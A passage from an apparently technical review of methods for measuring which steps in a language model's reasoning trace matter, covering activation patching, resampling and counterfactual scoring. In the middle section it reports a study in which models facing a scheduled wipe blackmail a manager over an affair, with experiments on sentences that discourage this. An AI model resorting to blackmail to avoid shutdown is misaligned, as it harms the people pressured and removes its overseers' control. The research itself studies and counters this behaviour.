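The average error is 0.5 before and after, so the false explanation scores 100 percent even though the error changed on every input. The post recommends looking at individual inputs instead of the average, and taking particular care with models that perform badly. This matters for reasoning traces because researchers often study problems a model solves only some of the time. For example, the twenty traces in Bogdan and colleagues' study came from problems the model solved in 25 to 75 percent of attempts.

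Redwood tested only small networks, but the same logic could apply to a reasoning step. Suppose line 2 of the pencil trace matters only because it contains the number 408. If this explanation is right, researchers could replace the line's activations with those from any line that reaches 408 through a different calculation, and the answers should not change. In practice, they would need many traces with matching values at matching positions, which would be rare. Redwood notes the same difficulty with ordinary text, where only one example in the data may have a particular combination of properties.

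### Natural values in unnatural combinations

Resampling makes each replacement value natural, but the combination of values may still never occur naturally. In the ring example, taking the first number from (5, 2) and the second from (2, 5) gives (5, 5). Each 5 is natural in its own place, but the pair has a gap of 0.

Causal scrubbing can create many such mixtures. In Redwood's test of its most detailed explanation of the parentheses network, a single run combined activations from up to 51 inputs. If the explanation had been exactly right, this mixing would not have lowered the score, so the lower score is evidence against it. But the score doesn't show whether the explanation left out useful information or the mixture disrupted the later layers.

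Li and Janson describe two ways a replacement value can distort a network's behavior. It can make the network process the input as if it were a different one, or it can conflict with the information in the unchanged components. In the second case, the network may behave in a way it never did on any training input. The same could happen if researchers overwrote line 2 of the pencil trace with activations from a problem about 12 boxes of 30. The new activations would represent 360, while line 3 would still subtract from 408.

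Li and Janson's measurements suggest that misleading values are a serious problem for resampling. On the name-completion task described earlier, their least damaging constant did 17.7 percent as much damage as resampling and 33 percent as much as averaging for the median component. Resampling therefore typically did more damage than averaging.

This seems to contradict Redwood because the two were answering different questions. If a component carries no relevant information, resampling it alone has no effect, whereas setting it to zero or its mean can still do damage. If it does carry relevant information, resampling removes that information and adds false information from another input. Resampling is therefore a good way to check that a step doesn't matter, but it can overstate the importance of one that does.

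The best constant can never do more damage on average than resampling, because resampling picks constants at random, and none of them does less average damage than the best one. The best constant may still be unnatural, since Li and Janson choose it only for its effect on the loss.

Swapping in activations from a closely matched prompt gave the results closest to those of the best constant. For the name task, the matched prompt had the same wording with different names, and the best constant did 88.9 percent as much damage as this swap. The swap's ranking of components had a correlation of 0.907 with the best constant's, compared with 0.828 for resampling and 0.590 for zeroing. For reasoning traces, this favours small changes, such as a different number in the same sentence. But activations from a matched prompt can still contain information about the original, and researchers have to construct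 a matched prompt for each task.

### Noise and token replacement

The way researchers corrupt a prompt can change which parts of the network look important. Zhang and Nanda compared two methods. One adds random noise to the numbers that represent the key words, and the other replaces those words with similar ones, such as "Colosseum" for "Eiffel Tower". When they looked for the layers that recall facts in GPT-2 XL, the effect of restoring the middle layers peaked two to five times as high with noise as with word replacement, where the peak was barely visible.

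To find out why, they looked at attention heads in GPT-2-small that complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". On normal prompts, these heads put 58 percent of their attention on the correct name. Replacing a name kept this pattern but reversed the two names' roles. Adding noise split the attention almost evenly between the names, at 26 and 21 percent. When they then restored the heads that normally steer this choice, the output recovered fully after name replacement but only about halfway after noise.

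Zhang and Nanda call this tentative evidence that noise disrupts the network's normal mechanism as well as removing information. They recommend token replacement where possible. But noise doesn't always exaggerate the peaks. On some arithmetic tasks in another model, token replacement produced sharper ones. All the models had at most 6 billion parameters and produced no reasoning traces, so the findings are only indirect evidence about traces. That evidence fits the general pattern that a plausible wrong number should disturb a model less than random characters.

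They also found that, after token replacement, the correct name had an average probability of only 0.03, so restoring a harmful component could lower it by at most 0.03. The effect of one known harmful head was visible in the difference in logits but not in the probability. Similarly, answer rates can miss the effect of a step that makes an answer less likely if that answer is already rare.

### When part of an activation has more effect than the whole

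Researchers often want to change one property of a step, such as the number it contains, and leave everything else alone. To do this, they look for a direction in the activations that represents the property, and patch only along that direction. If v is a direction of length 1, patching from input A into input B gives:

New activation = h(B) + (v · h(A) − v · h(B)) v

The dot products measure how far each activation extends along v. The rest of B's activation stays the same.

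*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed how this can produce a misleading result. Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first differs between inputs but doesn't affect later layers. The second can affect later layers but is always 0 on normal inputs. The paper calls the first direction disconnected and the second dormant.

Let h(A) = (2, 0) and h(B) = (−2, 0) (my numbers are not theirs, but the construction is). 

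Patching along the diagonal direction v = (1, 1)/√2 gives (0, 2). The dormant coordinate goes from 0 to 2, so the output changes as though the patch had transferred a meaningful property. But patching the whole activation gives (2, 0), which doesn't change the output because later layers don't use the only coordinate that changed.

Makelov and colleagues found real cases of this in the MLP layers of language models, on the name task and in recalling facts. They consider MLP layers especially prone to it because many directions in an MLP's activations have no effect on what it writes to the residual stream. They also found a direction in the residual stream that did seem to represent the right property, and confirmed its role with further experiments. Patching a direction can therefore work, but a change in the output isn't enough to show that the direction represents the right property.

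Makelov and colleagues discuss another reading of the same result. The component may contain two directions that both carry the property but normally cancel out, so patching only one reveals a real effect. In the example, patching along the other diagonal gives the equal and opposite result, (0, −2). Makelov and colleagues think it unlikely that so many layers would contain pairs that cancel perfectly. Wu and colleagues disputed their interpretation in a 2024 reply, and the disagreement has continued.

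*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) gives a more general account, proving that the effects of patching an activation's perpendicular parts add up approximately to the effect of patching the whole activation. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest moves the output in the opposite direction. In the example, the two diagonals contribute 2 and −2, which sum to 0.

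Methods that learn a direction often reward a larger effect, so they tend to find directions that move the answer more than a full replacement does. In one small model, a learned direction just before the output moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire input did. Across six small models, the ratio ranged from 2.0 to 4.8. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained the same method to match the effect of replacing the whole input, most of the excess disappeared, which is good evidence that the training objective caused most of it. Studies that patch a learned direction in a reasoning step should therefore also patch the whole activation and report both effects.

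### Repair by later layers

Patching can also make a component look less important than it is, because other parts of the network may compensate. McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect in 2023 after finding, according to Garg and Beck's summary, that ablating one layer caused others to make up for the loss. Rushing and Nanda later found similar self-repair in several families of models and traced part of it to the way networks rescale their activations.

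This is recovery in the sense used earlier, and it can happen within a single prediction, before the model writes another word. A reasoning model can also recover in its text, by writing "wait" and redoing the calculation, so the two kinds may add up. Studies of the Hydra effect end after one prediction, so they don't measure this combined recovery.

Garg and Beck studied how models compensate for damaged inputs rather than damaged components, which is closer to editing a reasoning trace. Their small models were trained only on clean number sequences, yet often predicted the next number correctly when some earlier ones were missing or wrong. The 10-layer model still got half its answers right with 40 percent of the positions corrupted. After further training on moderately corrupted sequences, it could tolerate 90 percent corruption. An edit that a model never saw in training can therefore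 be harmless, and training on similar edits can make the model more tolerant of them. But these sequences followed simple rules and were highly redundant, so a reasoning trace may be harder to repair.

### How far patched activations stray

*Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct study of unnatural activations. It examines how often patching produces activations outside a network's normal range, and when this matters.

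They start with a proof for the simplest case. Suppose all natural activations of some class lie within a circle of radius r. Take one point at the far right of the circle, at (r, 0) from the centre, and another at the top, at (0, r). Combining the first coordinate of one with the second coordinate of the other gives (r, r). By Pythagoras's theorem, its distance from the centre is:

√(r² + r²) = r√2 ≈ 1.41r

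The new point is outside the circle, although each of its coordinates is natural. Grant and colleagues extend the proof to any number of dimensions. For every convex shape (one without dents or holes) except a box with its sides parallel to the axes, some swap of coordinates will land outside the shape. The proof doesn't show how often this happens or how far outside the typical swap lands.

Grant and colleagues tested three common methods of altering language models' activations: adding the average difference between two groups of activations, reconstructing activations with a sparse autoencoder (a network that breaks them down into simpler features), and patching learned directions. They compared the altered activations with natural ones using the earth mover's distance, which measures how far one set of points would have to move to match another. All three methods produced larger distances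 than a comparison between two sets of natural activations. Grant and colleagues stress that this doesn't make the methods' conclusions wrong.

### Harmless and harmful divergence

An unnatural activation is harmless if the unnatural part has no effect on later layers. For example, if a layer multiplies its input h by a matrix W, adding a vector v for which Wv = 0 doesn't change the output, because W(h + v) = Wh. In the ring example, adding 10 to both numbers turns (4, 1) into (14, 11), which is far from any natural activation but still has a gap of 3. So a patch that produces an activation far from natural ones has not necessarily distorted the result.

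Grant and colleagues also construct a small network in which a patch gives the expected output for the wrong reason. The network has three hidden units, which output zero unless their input is positive, and it assigns an input to class A if the units' total is above zero. The natural activations are:

| Class | Activation | Hidden units | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 |
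| A | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 |
| B | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| B | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

The average difference between the classes is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the first B activation gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the hidden units are then 0, 0 and 0.5. The network now outputs A, as a researcher would expect if the difference represented the class. But this output comes entirely from the third unit, which is never active on natural inputs. Adding the difference to the other B activation also produces A, but through the first unit, which the network normally uses.

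If the researcher moves the first patched activation to the nearest mixture of natural A activations, it becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), and the total falls to zero. Grant and colleagues conclude that the original effect came from the unnatural part of the patch. But the corrected activation is the average of the two A activations, and the network doesn't classify it as A. So an average of natural activations can also be unnatural, as in the ring example.

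Zhao and colleagues used the same kind of patch to make a reasoning model follow inserted errors it had ignored. The patch may have increased the model's normal use of the altered steps, or activated something the model doesn't use when it reasons naturally. Their success rate doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

A patch can also cause changes that appear only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues extend their network with a third class, C, and an extra input from the context. On natural activations, the network answers C only if this input is at least 1. After the patch, it answers C whenever the input is above 0.75. A researcher who tested only inputs below 0.75 would miss the change. In a long trace, every new sentence changes the context, so such an effect has many opportunities to appear, although nobody has shown how often it does.

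### Training patches to stay closer to natural activations

To reduce the problem, Grant and colleagues add a penalty when training the method that learns which directions to patch. Let ĥ be the patched activation and h* the average of natural activations that have the properties the patch should produce. The penalty is:

Penalty = ½ ‖ĥ − h*‖² − ½ cos(ĥ, h*)

The first term grows with the distance between the two activations, and the second lowers the penalty the more closely their directions align. The full training objective adds this penalty, multiplied by an adjustable weight, to the usual reward for producing the expected output.

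In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small weight on the penalty brought the patched activations closer to natural ones without reducing the method's accuracy. On an artificial task with ten classes, a version that used only the penalty reduced the earth mover's distance from 0.032 to 0.007, and accuracy stayed above 99 percent. The learned directions also worked better on classes held out of training. Across 30 training runs, larger distances were associated with worse performance on these classes.

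The penalty has several limits, most of which Grant and colleagues acknowledge. It reduces harmless and harmful divergence alike, and a small distance doesn't guarantee that the patch avoids unused pathways. Used alone, the penalty has worked only in simple artificial settings. Its target is an average, which may itself be unnatural if the activations form a ring or separate clusters. Grant and colleagues did not apply the penalty to reasoning steps, which would require natural examples with known properties, such as many lines that all produce 408.

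### Blocking attention to a sentence in a real trace

Bogdan and colleagues tested an internal intervention on full reasoning traces. They blocked attention to one sentence at a time, in every layer and head, while the model processed the rest of the original text. For each later token, they calculated the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without the block, then averaged the logarithms of these values over each later sentence. This gives a score for how much each sentence affects each later one.

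The score is a direct effect in the sense used earlier, because the later text stays fixed. It still includes some indirect influence, since blocking sentence 40 also changes the activations of sentences 41 to 89, which sentence 90 can attend to. The score measures how predictable the later text is, not whether the final answer changes. In the pencil trace, blocking line 2 would probably make the 408 in line 3 much less predictable, even if the model still answered 393.

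Bogdan and colleagues state that the method assumes blocking attention doesn't cause problematic off-distribution behaviour. They checked this by comparing its scores with those from resampling, which doesn't depend on that assumption. The two sets of scores were positively correlated in 19 of the 20 traces. The average correlation of 0.20 mentioned earlier has a 95 percent interval of 0.12 to 0.27, and the higher figure for nearby sentences has an interval of 0.27 to 0.40.

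The consistency across traces is good evidence that the two methods measure something in common, and Bogdan and colleagues consider the correlations substantial. But a correlation of 0.20 is too weak to confirm the assumption, because blocking attention could still disturb the model in other ways. Correlating resampling scores from one half of the rollouts with scores from the other half would help show how much of the disagreement between the methods is noise. If the two halves had a correlation of only 0.3, then 0.20 would be impressive, but if they had a correlation of 0.9, noise could explain little of the disagreement.

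Despite the objections to it, mean ablation may disrupt a reasoning model less than deletion does, since it generally changed the activations of later steps less in Nikankin and colleagues' experiments. But a smaller change doesn't necessarily mean a more accurate measurement, because some of the step's information could still have reached the later steps.

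## Letting the model write the step again

Forward resampling is the edit from the deletion table that leaves nothing unusual in the text: cut the trace just before a step and let the model continue. To turn this into a measurement, researchers repeat it many times and compare the results with rollouts that keep the step. For line 2 of the pencil trace, which corrects 398 to 408, the procedure is:

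1. Keep the question and line 1. Have the model write everything else, through to a final answer, 100 times.
2. Keep the question and lines 1 and 2, and do the same.
3. Tally the answers in each batch and compare the two tallies.

In the first batch, the model can write any second line it likes. In the second, it has already written the correction.

All the text stays on-policy because the model wrote everything before the cut and samples everything after it, so no splice can introduce an improbable sentence. In the earlier notation, the edited trace is a natural trace, so b equals c and the bias c − b is zero. The whole drop therefore measures the step's importance relative to whatever the model would otherwise have written.

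This holds only if the continuations use the same sampling settings as the original trace. Different settings may explain why one of the models von Recum and colleagues tested wrote five times as much after a harmless edit.

In the rollouts that keep line 2, the model also writes line 3 afresh, so each batch helps score two steps. A trace of 150 steps therefore needs 151 batches instead of 300. But neighbouring scores share errors. If a batch happens to contain too many right answers, the step before it looks more helpful than it is, and the step after it looks less helpful.

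### Single words that change the answer

The method's forerunner worked with tokens instead of sentences. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) studied short step-by-step answers from GPT-3.5. At each position, they substituted up to ten alternative tokens that the model gave a probability of at least 5 percent, and sampled 30 continuations from each. They weighted the final answers by the probability of the token that led to them, and used a statistical model to find positions where the weighted answers changed suddenly.

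Some of the changes were large. In one question, the model had to identify an American actress born on June 19, 1972. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely until the 34th token, when the model named Mia Sara, who was born in a different year. After that, almost every continuation gave the wrong answer. In a word problem, the most likely answer depended on whether the model wrote an opening bracket or the word "by". The share of responses with at least one such change ranged from zero on a coin-flipping task to 63 percent on a task that involved joining the last letters of names.

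Inserting each alternative token ensures that the less likely ones get sampled, and their probabilities are known exactly. There are far too many possible sentences to list, so sentence-level studies have to rely on the alternatives the model happens to produce.

### Counterfactual importance

Bogdan and colleagues define two scores from their 100 rollouts per sentence. Let S be the original sentence and T the one the model writes in its place. With D as the KL divergence:

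Resampling importance = D( answers with T ‖ answers with S )

Counterfactual importance = D( answers with T, when T is unlike S ‖ answers with S )

T often repeats or paraphrases S, and such rollouts reveal little about what would happen without S, so the second score excludes them. To identify them, the researchers use an embedding model, which converts each sentence into a list of numbers so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. They count T as different from S if the cosine similarity of the two lists, which is 1 when they point in the same direction, is below 0.8. That threshold was the median for the pairs in their data, so about half of all resampled sentences count as different.

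In the main example, a model has to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first calculates that five digits of four bits each make 20. The right answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three bits. The chance of a right answer falls steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12 as the model's reasoning moves toward 20. It then rises sharply at sentence 13, where the model proposes converting the number to decimal and finding the number of bits from that.

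The paper lists five sentences that the model wrote when it resampled sentence 13. Three led to wrong answers, including one that started converting the first digit straight to binary. The two that led to right answers were "Let me try converting the number to decimal first" and a proposal to convert it step by step. The first essentially repeats sentence 13, and the filter should remove alternatives like that.

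Forced answers don't show the role of sentence 13 at all, because at that point the model has proposed the conversion but not done it. This helps explain why, as described earlier, calculations scored higher with forced answers, while plans and expressions of uncertainty scored higher with rollouts. Plans and expressions of uncertainty also scored highly in a second model, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's output.

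Bogdan and colleagues conclude that high-level sentences steer the reasoning and that the preceding text often predetermines calculations. This is plausible, but the two scores are based on different comparisons, so the new ranking doesn't show that the old one was an artefact.

### What the similarity filter keeps and discards

The filter may also be partly responsible for the low scores of calculations. "17 × 24 = 408" and "17 × 24 = 398" differ by two digits, and an embedding model would probably rate them as nearly identical. The filter would then discard the wrong product, the alternative most likely to change the answer, but it might keep "I'll split 24 into 20 and 4", which leads to the same answer by another route. The calculation would look unimportant because the filter had removed the cases in which it went wrong.

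The threshold is arbitrary. A median depends on the traces in the dataset, so the same two sentences could count as similar in one study but not in another. Macar and colleagues also use the median, but with a different embedding model, so their cutoff may not be equivalent to the earlier study's. Researchers can at least repeat the analysis with several thresholds and report whether the ranking of steps changes.

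Another problem is that when the model is nearly certain what to write, few of the alternatives it produces differ enough from the original step. Calculations and restatements of the problem produced the fewest differing alternatives, and Bogdan and colleagues warn that the score becomes unreliable with fewer than about ten. If the true rate of an answer is 50 percent, the standard error of the estimate is 5 percentage points with 100 rollouts, 16 points with 10 and 22 points with 5.

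Scarcity also pushes the KL divergence upwards, because the measure is never negative and random differences between two samples can't cancel out. For a step with no effect, K possible answers, m rollouts without the step and n with it, the expected score is roughly:

(K − 1)/2 · (1/m + 1/n)

With two answers and 100 rollouts on each side, this error is 0.01. With only 5 unlike alternatives, it is about 0.1, a third of the score that the correction in the pencil trace received. Calculations have the fewest unlike alternatives, so the error should raise their scores and can't explain why they scored below plans.

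### When the content comes back later

Even if the new sentence is unlike the old one, the model may express the same idea a few lines further on. The rollout then measures the effect of delaying the idea, not of losing it. Macar and colleagues measure how persistent a sentence's content is with what they call its resilience:

1. Resample from the sentence's position.
2. Among the new sentences, find the one most similar to the original.
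3. If the similarity is above the threshold, add one to the count, move to that sentence and resample from there.
4. Stop when no new sentence is similar enough, or after a set number of rounds.

The count is the resilience score. Their second measure, counterfactual++ importance, uses only the rollouts from which the content has disappeared entirely:

Counterfactual++ importance = D( answers when nothing from the cut onwards resembles S ‖ answers with S )

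They applied both measures to the simulated company in which a model may resort to blackmail. The model reads in the company's emails that a manager will wipe it at 5 p.m. and is having an affair. For each of four open models, the researchers took 20 traces that ended in blackmail and sampled 100 rollouts per sentence. Another language model sorted the outcomes into six classes, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail.

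Ordinary counterfactual importance was about the same for every type of sentence, but counterfactual++ importance varied by type. It was highest for sentences that formulated a plan, such as one proposing an email that threatens to expose the affair. Statements about the model's own survival scored only about 0.001 to 0.003, and their content disappeared after one to four rounds.

The result for plans is less convincing than it looks, because the method selects rollouts by what the model writes later. Suppose a model blackmails the manager in 60 percent of rollouts, whether or not it writes a certain planning sentence at this point, and always states the plan somewhere before acting on it. The sentence then has no effect on the blackmail rate. But the rollouts in which the plan never appears all end without blackmail, so the method compares a rate of 60 percent with the sentence to a rate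 of zero without the plan, which makes the sentence look decisive.

The selected rollouts can also be unusual as a group. If the model would restate the idea with a probability of 0.8 at each of three points, it leaves it out at all three in only 0.8 percent of cases. The model would therefore rarely write the whole trace, even though each sentence in it is on-policy.

This kind of selection would usually exaggerate a sentence's importance, so the result for survival statements is stronger because their scores still stayed close to zero. Inserting such statements into traces also made almost no difference. Macar and colleagues caution that they tested only the text, so a goal the model represents internally but doesn't state could still have an effect.

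### Inserted sentences compared with resampled ones

The same study contains the most direct comparison of on-policy and off-policy edits. The researchers tried to discourage blackmail by inserting sentences that expressed doubt, raised an ethical concern, considered the consequences, suggested an alternative, called for a pause or questioned the plan. They did the same in a related scenario about whistleblowing. The sentences came from four sources:

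- the researchers, who wrote them by hand
- other models' traces
- the same model's other traces
- resampling, in which the model wrote many candidates at that exact point and the researchers kept those with the intended meaning

The first three kinds barely changed the rates of blackmail and whistleblowing. Resampled sentences had much larger effects, and some eliminated the behaviour. The researchers inserted the sentences at the five most important positions in each trace, but the pattern was similar at random positions.

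They also classified what happened in the text immediately around each insertion, and repeated this part of the experiment on mathematics problems:

| Scenario | Source of the sentence | No effect | Acknowledged only | Plan changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail | Other models | 26.1% | 9.7% | 64.2% |
| Blackmail | Handwritten | 24.5% | 10.7% | 64.7% |
| Blackmail | Same model, other trace | 27.6% | 10.3% | 62.0% |
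| Blackmail | Resampled | 11.4% | 21.1% | 67.4% |
| Whistleblowing | Other models | 25.7% | 3.8% | 70.5% |
| Whistleblowing | Handwritten | 14.0% | 7.5% | 78.5% |
| Whistleblowing | Same model, other trace | 17.8% | 4.5% | 77.8% |
| Whistleblowing | Resampled | 7.1% | 5.5% | 87.4% |
| Mathematics | Other models | 24.2% | 25.9% | 49.9% |
| Mathematics | Handwritten | 9.2% | 26.2% | 64.7% |
| Mathematics | Same model, other trace | 22.5% | 28.9% | 48.6% |
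| Mathematics | Resampled | 32.3% | 12.6% | 55.1% |

In the blackmail scenario, the models ignored resampled sentences less than half as often as the other sentences. Most of the difference was because they more often acknowledged resampled sentences without acting on them. They changed their plans only 3 to 5 percentage points more often with resampled sentences, though this gap was larger in the whistleblowing scenario.

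In mathematics, the order reversed. The models ignored resampled sentences most often, 32.3 percent of the time, and handwritten ones least often, 9.2 percent of the time. Macar and colleagues suggest that mathematical corrections depend less on context. Resampled sentences still had a slightly larger average local effect, at 3.84 on a scale from 0 to 5, compared with 3.49 to 3.59 for the others.

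The reversal shows that when a model ignores a sentence, this is not a reliable sign that the sentence is off-policy. Models often raise a doubt and then drop it. If they do this naturally, a resampled doubt should have no effect in many cases.

It is also unclear how much the sentences' origin affected the results. A language model receives only text, so if a person and the model write the same sentence after the same opening, the model assigns the same probabilities to what follows. The four sources can therefore have different effects only because their sentences differ, either in how probable they are or in what they express.

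The published examples suggest that resampled and handwritten sentences express doubt quite differently. In one example, the model has just written that the manager's lover might have his passcode and could interfere. The resampled sentence, "However, that's speculative", rejects this idea, and the model moves on to another plan. In a handwritten example, the preceding sentence reports an email stating that only the manager can start the wipe. The inserted sentence, "Actually, I'm not sure about this", has no clear target because there is little there to be unsure about, and the model carries on as before.

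Resampling also produces a usable expression of doubt only at points where the model is likely to express doubt. If the researchers found more candidate sentences at those points, the comparison would mix the effect of the sentence with the effect of its position.

Another experiment gives some reason to think that content matters more than probability. An AI agent that could see the model's token probabilities wrote sentences to insert, but these still had less effect than resampled ones. Macar and colleagues take this as evidence that matching the model's distribution matters more than raw probability. We would also expect this result if the agent's sentences were probable but vague. Researchers could separate the two explanations by comparing pairs of sentences that make the same specific objection at the same point but differ greatly in probability.

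### Importance as advantage

The advantage, which Du and colleagues borrow from reinforcement learning, needs no similarity filter because the original step stays among the alternatives. Let V be the probability of the chosen answer when the model continues from the text before the step, and Q the probability when it continues from the text including the step. Then:

Advantage = Q − V

They estimate each probability from 50 rollouts. Unlike the KL divergence, the advantage doesn't change when the model merely switches between two other answers.

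The cost of including the original step is that the score shrinks when the model was likely to write that step anyway. If p is the probability of writing it, and Q′ the average probability of the answer after any other step, then V = pQ + (1 − p)Q′, and so:

Q − V = (1 − p)(Q − Q′)

Suppose the model writes the correction in 80 percent of rollouts from line 1 of the pencil trace. The answer 393 follows 90 percent of the time after the correction and 60 percent of the time after any other step. V is then 0.8 · 0.9 + 0.2 · 0.6 = 0.84, and the correction's advantage is 0.90 − 0.84 = 0.06. Comparing the correction only with other steps gives a larger difference, 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30.

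Dividing the advantage by 1 − p would recover the larger number, but it would also multiply the sampling error by five and require a rule for deciding when two differently worded steps are the same. Du and colleagues cite the need for such a rule as their reason for not testing the larger measure.

In the extreme case, a logically necessary step scores zero. Du and colleagues give the example of a model evaluating a Boolean expression, such as "(true and false) or (not false)". One step works out that "not false" is true, and the whole expression is true only because of it, so a model that got this step wrong would give the wrong answer. But a capable model gets it right every time, so Q and V are both 1 and the advantage is zero. The comparison with other steps is undefined because there are no other steps to sample.

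Du and colleagues don't consider this a flaw, since the step doesn't make the answer any more predictable. Their measure is reasonable for finding where a trace could have gone differently, but it is the wrong one for deciding which lines can safely be removed, because the line that evaluates "not false" might be indispensable.

### How rare the consequential steps are

Du and colleagues call a step consequential if it changes the probability of the model's original answer by more than 0.1. They tested small Qwen3 models on six sets of math problems, mostly with the models' long reasoning mode switched off. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model, 1.8 percent of steps were consequential. With long reasoning switched on, about 0.5 percent were, or one or two steps in a trace of 300.

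At worst, comparing two neighbouring steps with 50 rollouts each can reliably detect only a change of about 0.28, and detecting a change of 0.1 would take about 392 rollouts per step. The researchers therefore use changepoint detection, which divides the series of estimates into flat stretches and adds a break only where it improves the fit enough. If the stretch on one side of a break contains 25 steps, the algorithm can pool their 1,250 rollouts. A step counts as consequential if the jump very probably exceeds 0.1 and the break can only be at that step.

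To check the method, they split the rollouts into two equal groups and identified the consequential steps in one group. Between 97 and 99 percent of those steps also showed up in the other. When they compared each pair of neighbouring steps separately, only 10 to 36 percent of the apparent effects reappeared. If a study scores every step from a few dozen rollouts and then discusses the highest scores, those scores are probably noise much of the time.

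The 1.8 percent figure is probably an underestimate because the method is strict. In simulations, it found 96 percent of jumps of 0.3 but only about half of jumps of 0.15. It also discarded about a quarter of the jumps that were large enough because it couldn't tie them to one step.

A reasoning trace can have a large effect even if no single step does, because the effect can build up slowly. When the model with long reasoning reached a wrong answer, it did so gradually in 59 percent of cases and suddenly in 24 percent. Macar and colleagues found something similar when they gave a model multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, then added more and more of the resulting reasoning to a prompt without the hint. The hinted answer usually became more likely gradually, with no single sentence responsible.

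Other traces have few consequential steps because the model was likely to succeed from the start. With long reasoning switched on, a right answer was more likely than not at every step in 61 percent of responses, up from 24 percent with it off.

Consequential steps are also hard to recognise by reading. Two sentences in one geometry trace begin "Alternatively, maybe" and suggest looking for a mistake. The first had no effect on the answer, while the second raised the answer's probability from about 52 to 94 percent. When Du and colleagues asked language models to find the consequential steps from the text, the best one scored about a ninth of the highest score possible given the noise in the measurements. Models trained for the task did much better on traces with wrong answers, but still did poorly on traces with right ones.

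### The later steps change too

Forward resampling measures a step's total effect, because the model rewrites everything after the step. Bogdan and colleagues measure how one sentence affects later ones by comparing how often a later sentence appears, in some form, with and without the earlier one. In a problem about counting digits in page numbers, a plan to count the 4s in the units place made the sentence that begins the counting 39 percentage points more likely. Later in the solution, the sentence "Wait, that seems quite a large difference" made a full recheck 32 percentage points more likely.

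The plan's score therefore includes the effect of the calculations it leads to. If the plan is replaced, the model writes different calculations, so the rollouts can't show which lines of the original trace the model relied on. In the pencil trace, they can show that the correction made 393 more likely, but not whether line 3 took its 408 from line 2, because line 3 is no longer there. Answering that requires a replacement that keeps the later text, and the model wouldn't naturally write most such replacements.

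### The cost of 150 steps

Bogdan and colleagues' traces had about 29 tokens per sentence, so a trace of 150 sentences would have about 4,400. A rollout from the first sentence has to produce nearly all of this again, and a rollout from the last produces almost none, for an average of about 2,200 tokens. Assuming that new traces are about as long as the original, the totals are:

| Rollouts per step | Total rollouts | Tokens generated |
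|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7,500 | 16 million |
| 100 | 15,000 | 33 million |
| 392 | 59,000 | 129 million |

Forced answers need as many samples as resampling, but each is only a few tokens long. The token-level method uses about a million tokens per GPT-3.5 response, even for short texts. Macar and colleagues name the computation required as the main limitation of resampling and consider resampling better suited to offline analysis than to live monitoring.

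Neighbouring steps usually have similar answer distributions, so pooling them can reduce the number of samples needed. *Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026) studied two 8-billion-parameter models on 100 multiple-choice questions, with 200 continuations for each likely next token at the sampled points. Most of the jaggedness in estimates from small samples was sampling noise, which halves when the number of samples quadruples. The paper's method first finds sudden changes in the answer distribution, then averages neighbouring estimates between them. For the reasoning model, this made 5 samples about as accurate as 25 without smoothing, and 30 about as accurate as 93. With 100 samples, it made almost no difference.

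The savings are smallest around the largest changes, where accuracy matters most. Near changes of 0.2 or more, the smoothed estimates were slightly worse than the raw ones. Sampling at wider intervals also blurs these changes. With 30 samples, the error near a change rose from 0.07 when the researchers sampled every fourth token to 0.16 when they sampled every sixteenth and effectively missed the change.

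Researchers can also sample far fewer rollouts per trace by studying types of sentence instead of individual ones. To find out what affects a model's decisions about job applicants, Macar and colleagues generated 500 traces for each version of a résumé and sampled one rollout per sentence. They grouped similar sentences and averaged the effects within each group. The sentence "But the question is whether he should be interviewed" made the model more likely to say yes for most of the résumés, by as much as 7.5 percentage points. This design can't show whether a sentence mattered in a particular trace.

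A researcher studying a single trace could sample every step a few times, then use most of the rollouts on the steps that seem to matter. The final scores should come from new rollouts, because the steps that look most important in a small sample do so partly by chance. When Du and colleagues used new rollouts to remeasure the effects that step-by-step comparisons had flagged, the effects shrank to between 15 and 59 percent of their original size.

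## Filling the gap while keeping the later steps

A safety team that finds a worrying line in a model's reasoning trace may want to know whether the model used that line to make its decision. Forward resampling can't show this because it rewrites the later steps, so the team needs to measure the line's direct effect.

People who investigate failures of AI agents have the same problem. In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) redraws one step of an agent's run and has the agent redo the rest. This can make irrelevant early steps look important, so Shah blames the latest step at which a redraw still changes the outcome by more than chance. Shah leaves direct effects to future work. When Mahale applied this rule to 60 runs of the four-step chain described earlier, it always picked the final copying step. Mahale's own version of the total effect was largest for the retrieval step in 52 of the 60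 runs. Both answers are reasonable, since the retrieval supplied the value and the copying step settled the outcome, but neither method measures a direct effect.

Keeping the later steps is hardest when they depend closely on the step being changed. In this chain, if the retrieved value changes, a copying step that is 90 percent reliable has a 10 percent chance of producing the kept value, and one that is 99 percent reliable has only a 1 percent chance. Averaging over all redraws hides this difference, because half of them leave the retrieved value unchanged and the average is 50 percent however reliable the copying is. Mahale therefore reports redraws that change the retrieved value separately from those that don't.

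Counterfactual infilling tries to avoid such contradictions by replacing the step with text that fits what comes before and after it.

### Averaging over plausible replacements

The idea comes from research on image classifiers. To find out which part of a photo a classifier uses, researchers used to blur a region or fill it with noise or an average colour. Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, objected that this produces images far from anything in the training data. They had a generative model fill the region to match its surroundings, and defined the classifier's prediction without the region as an average over possible fills:

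P(class | rest) = Σ P(fill | rest) · P(class | rest, fill)

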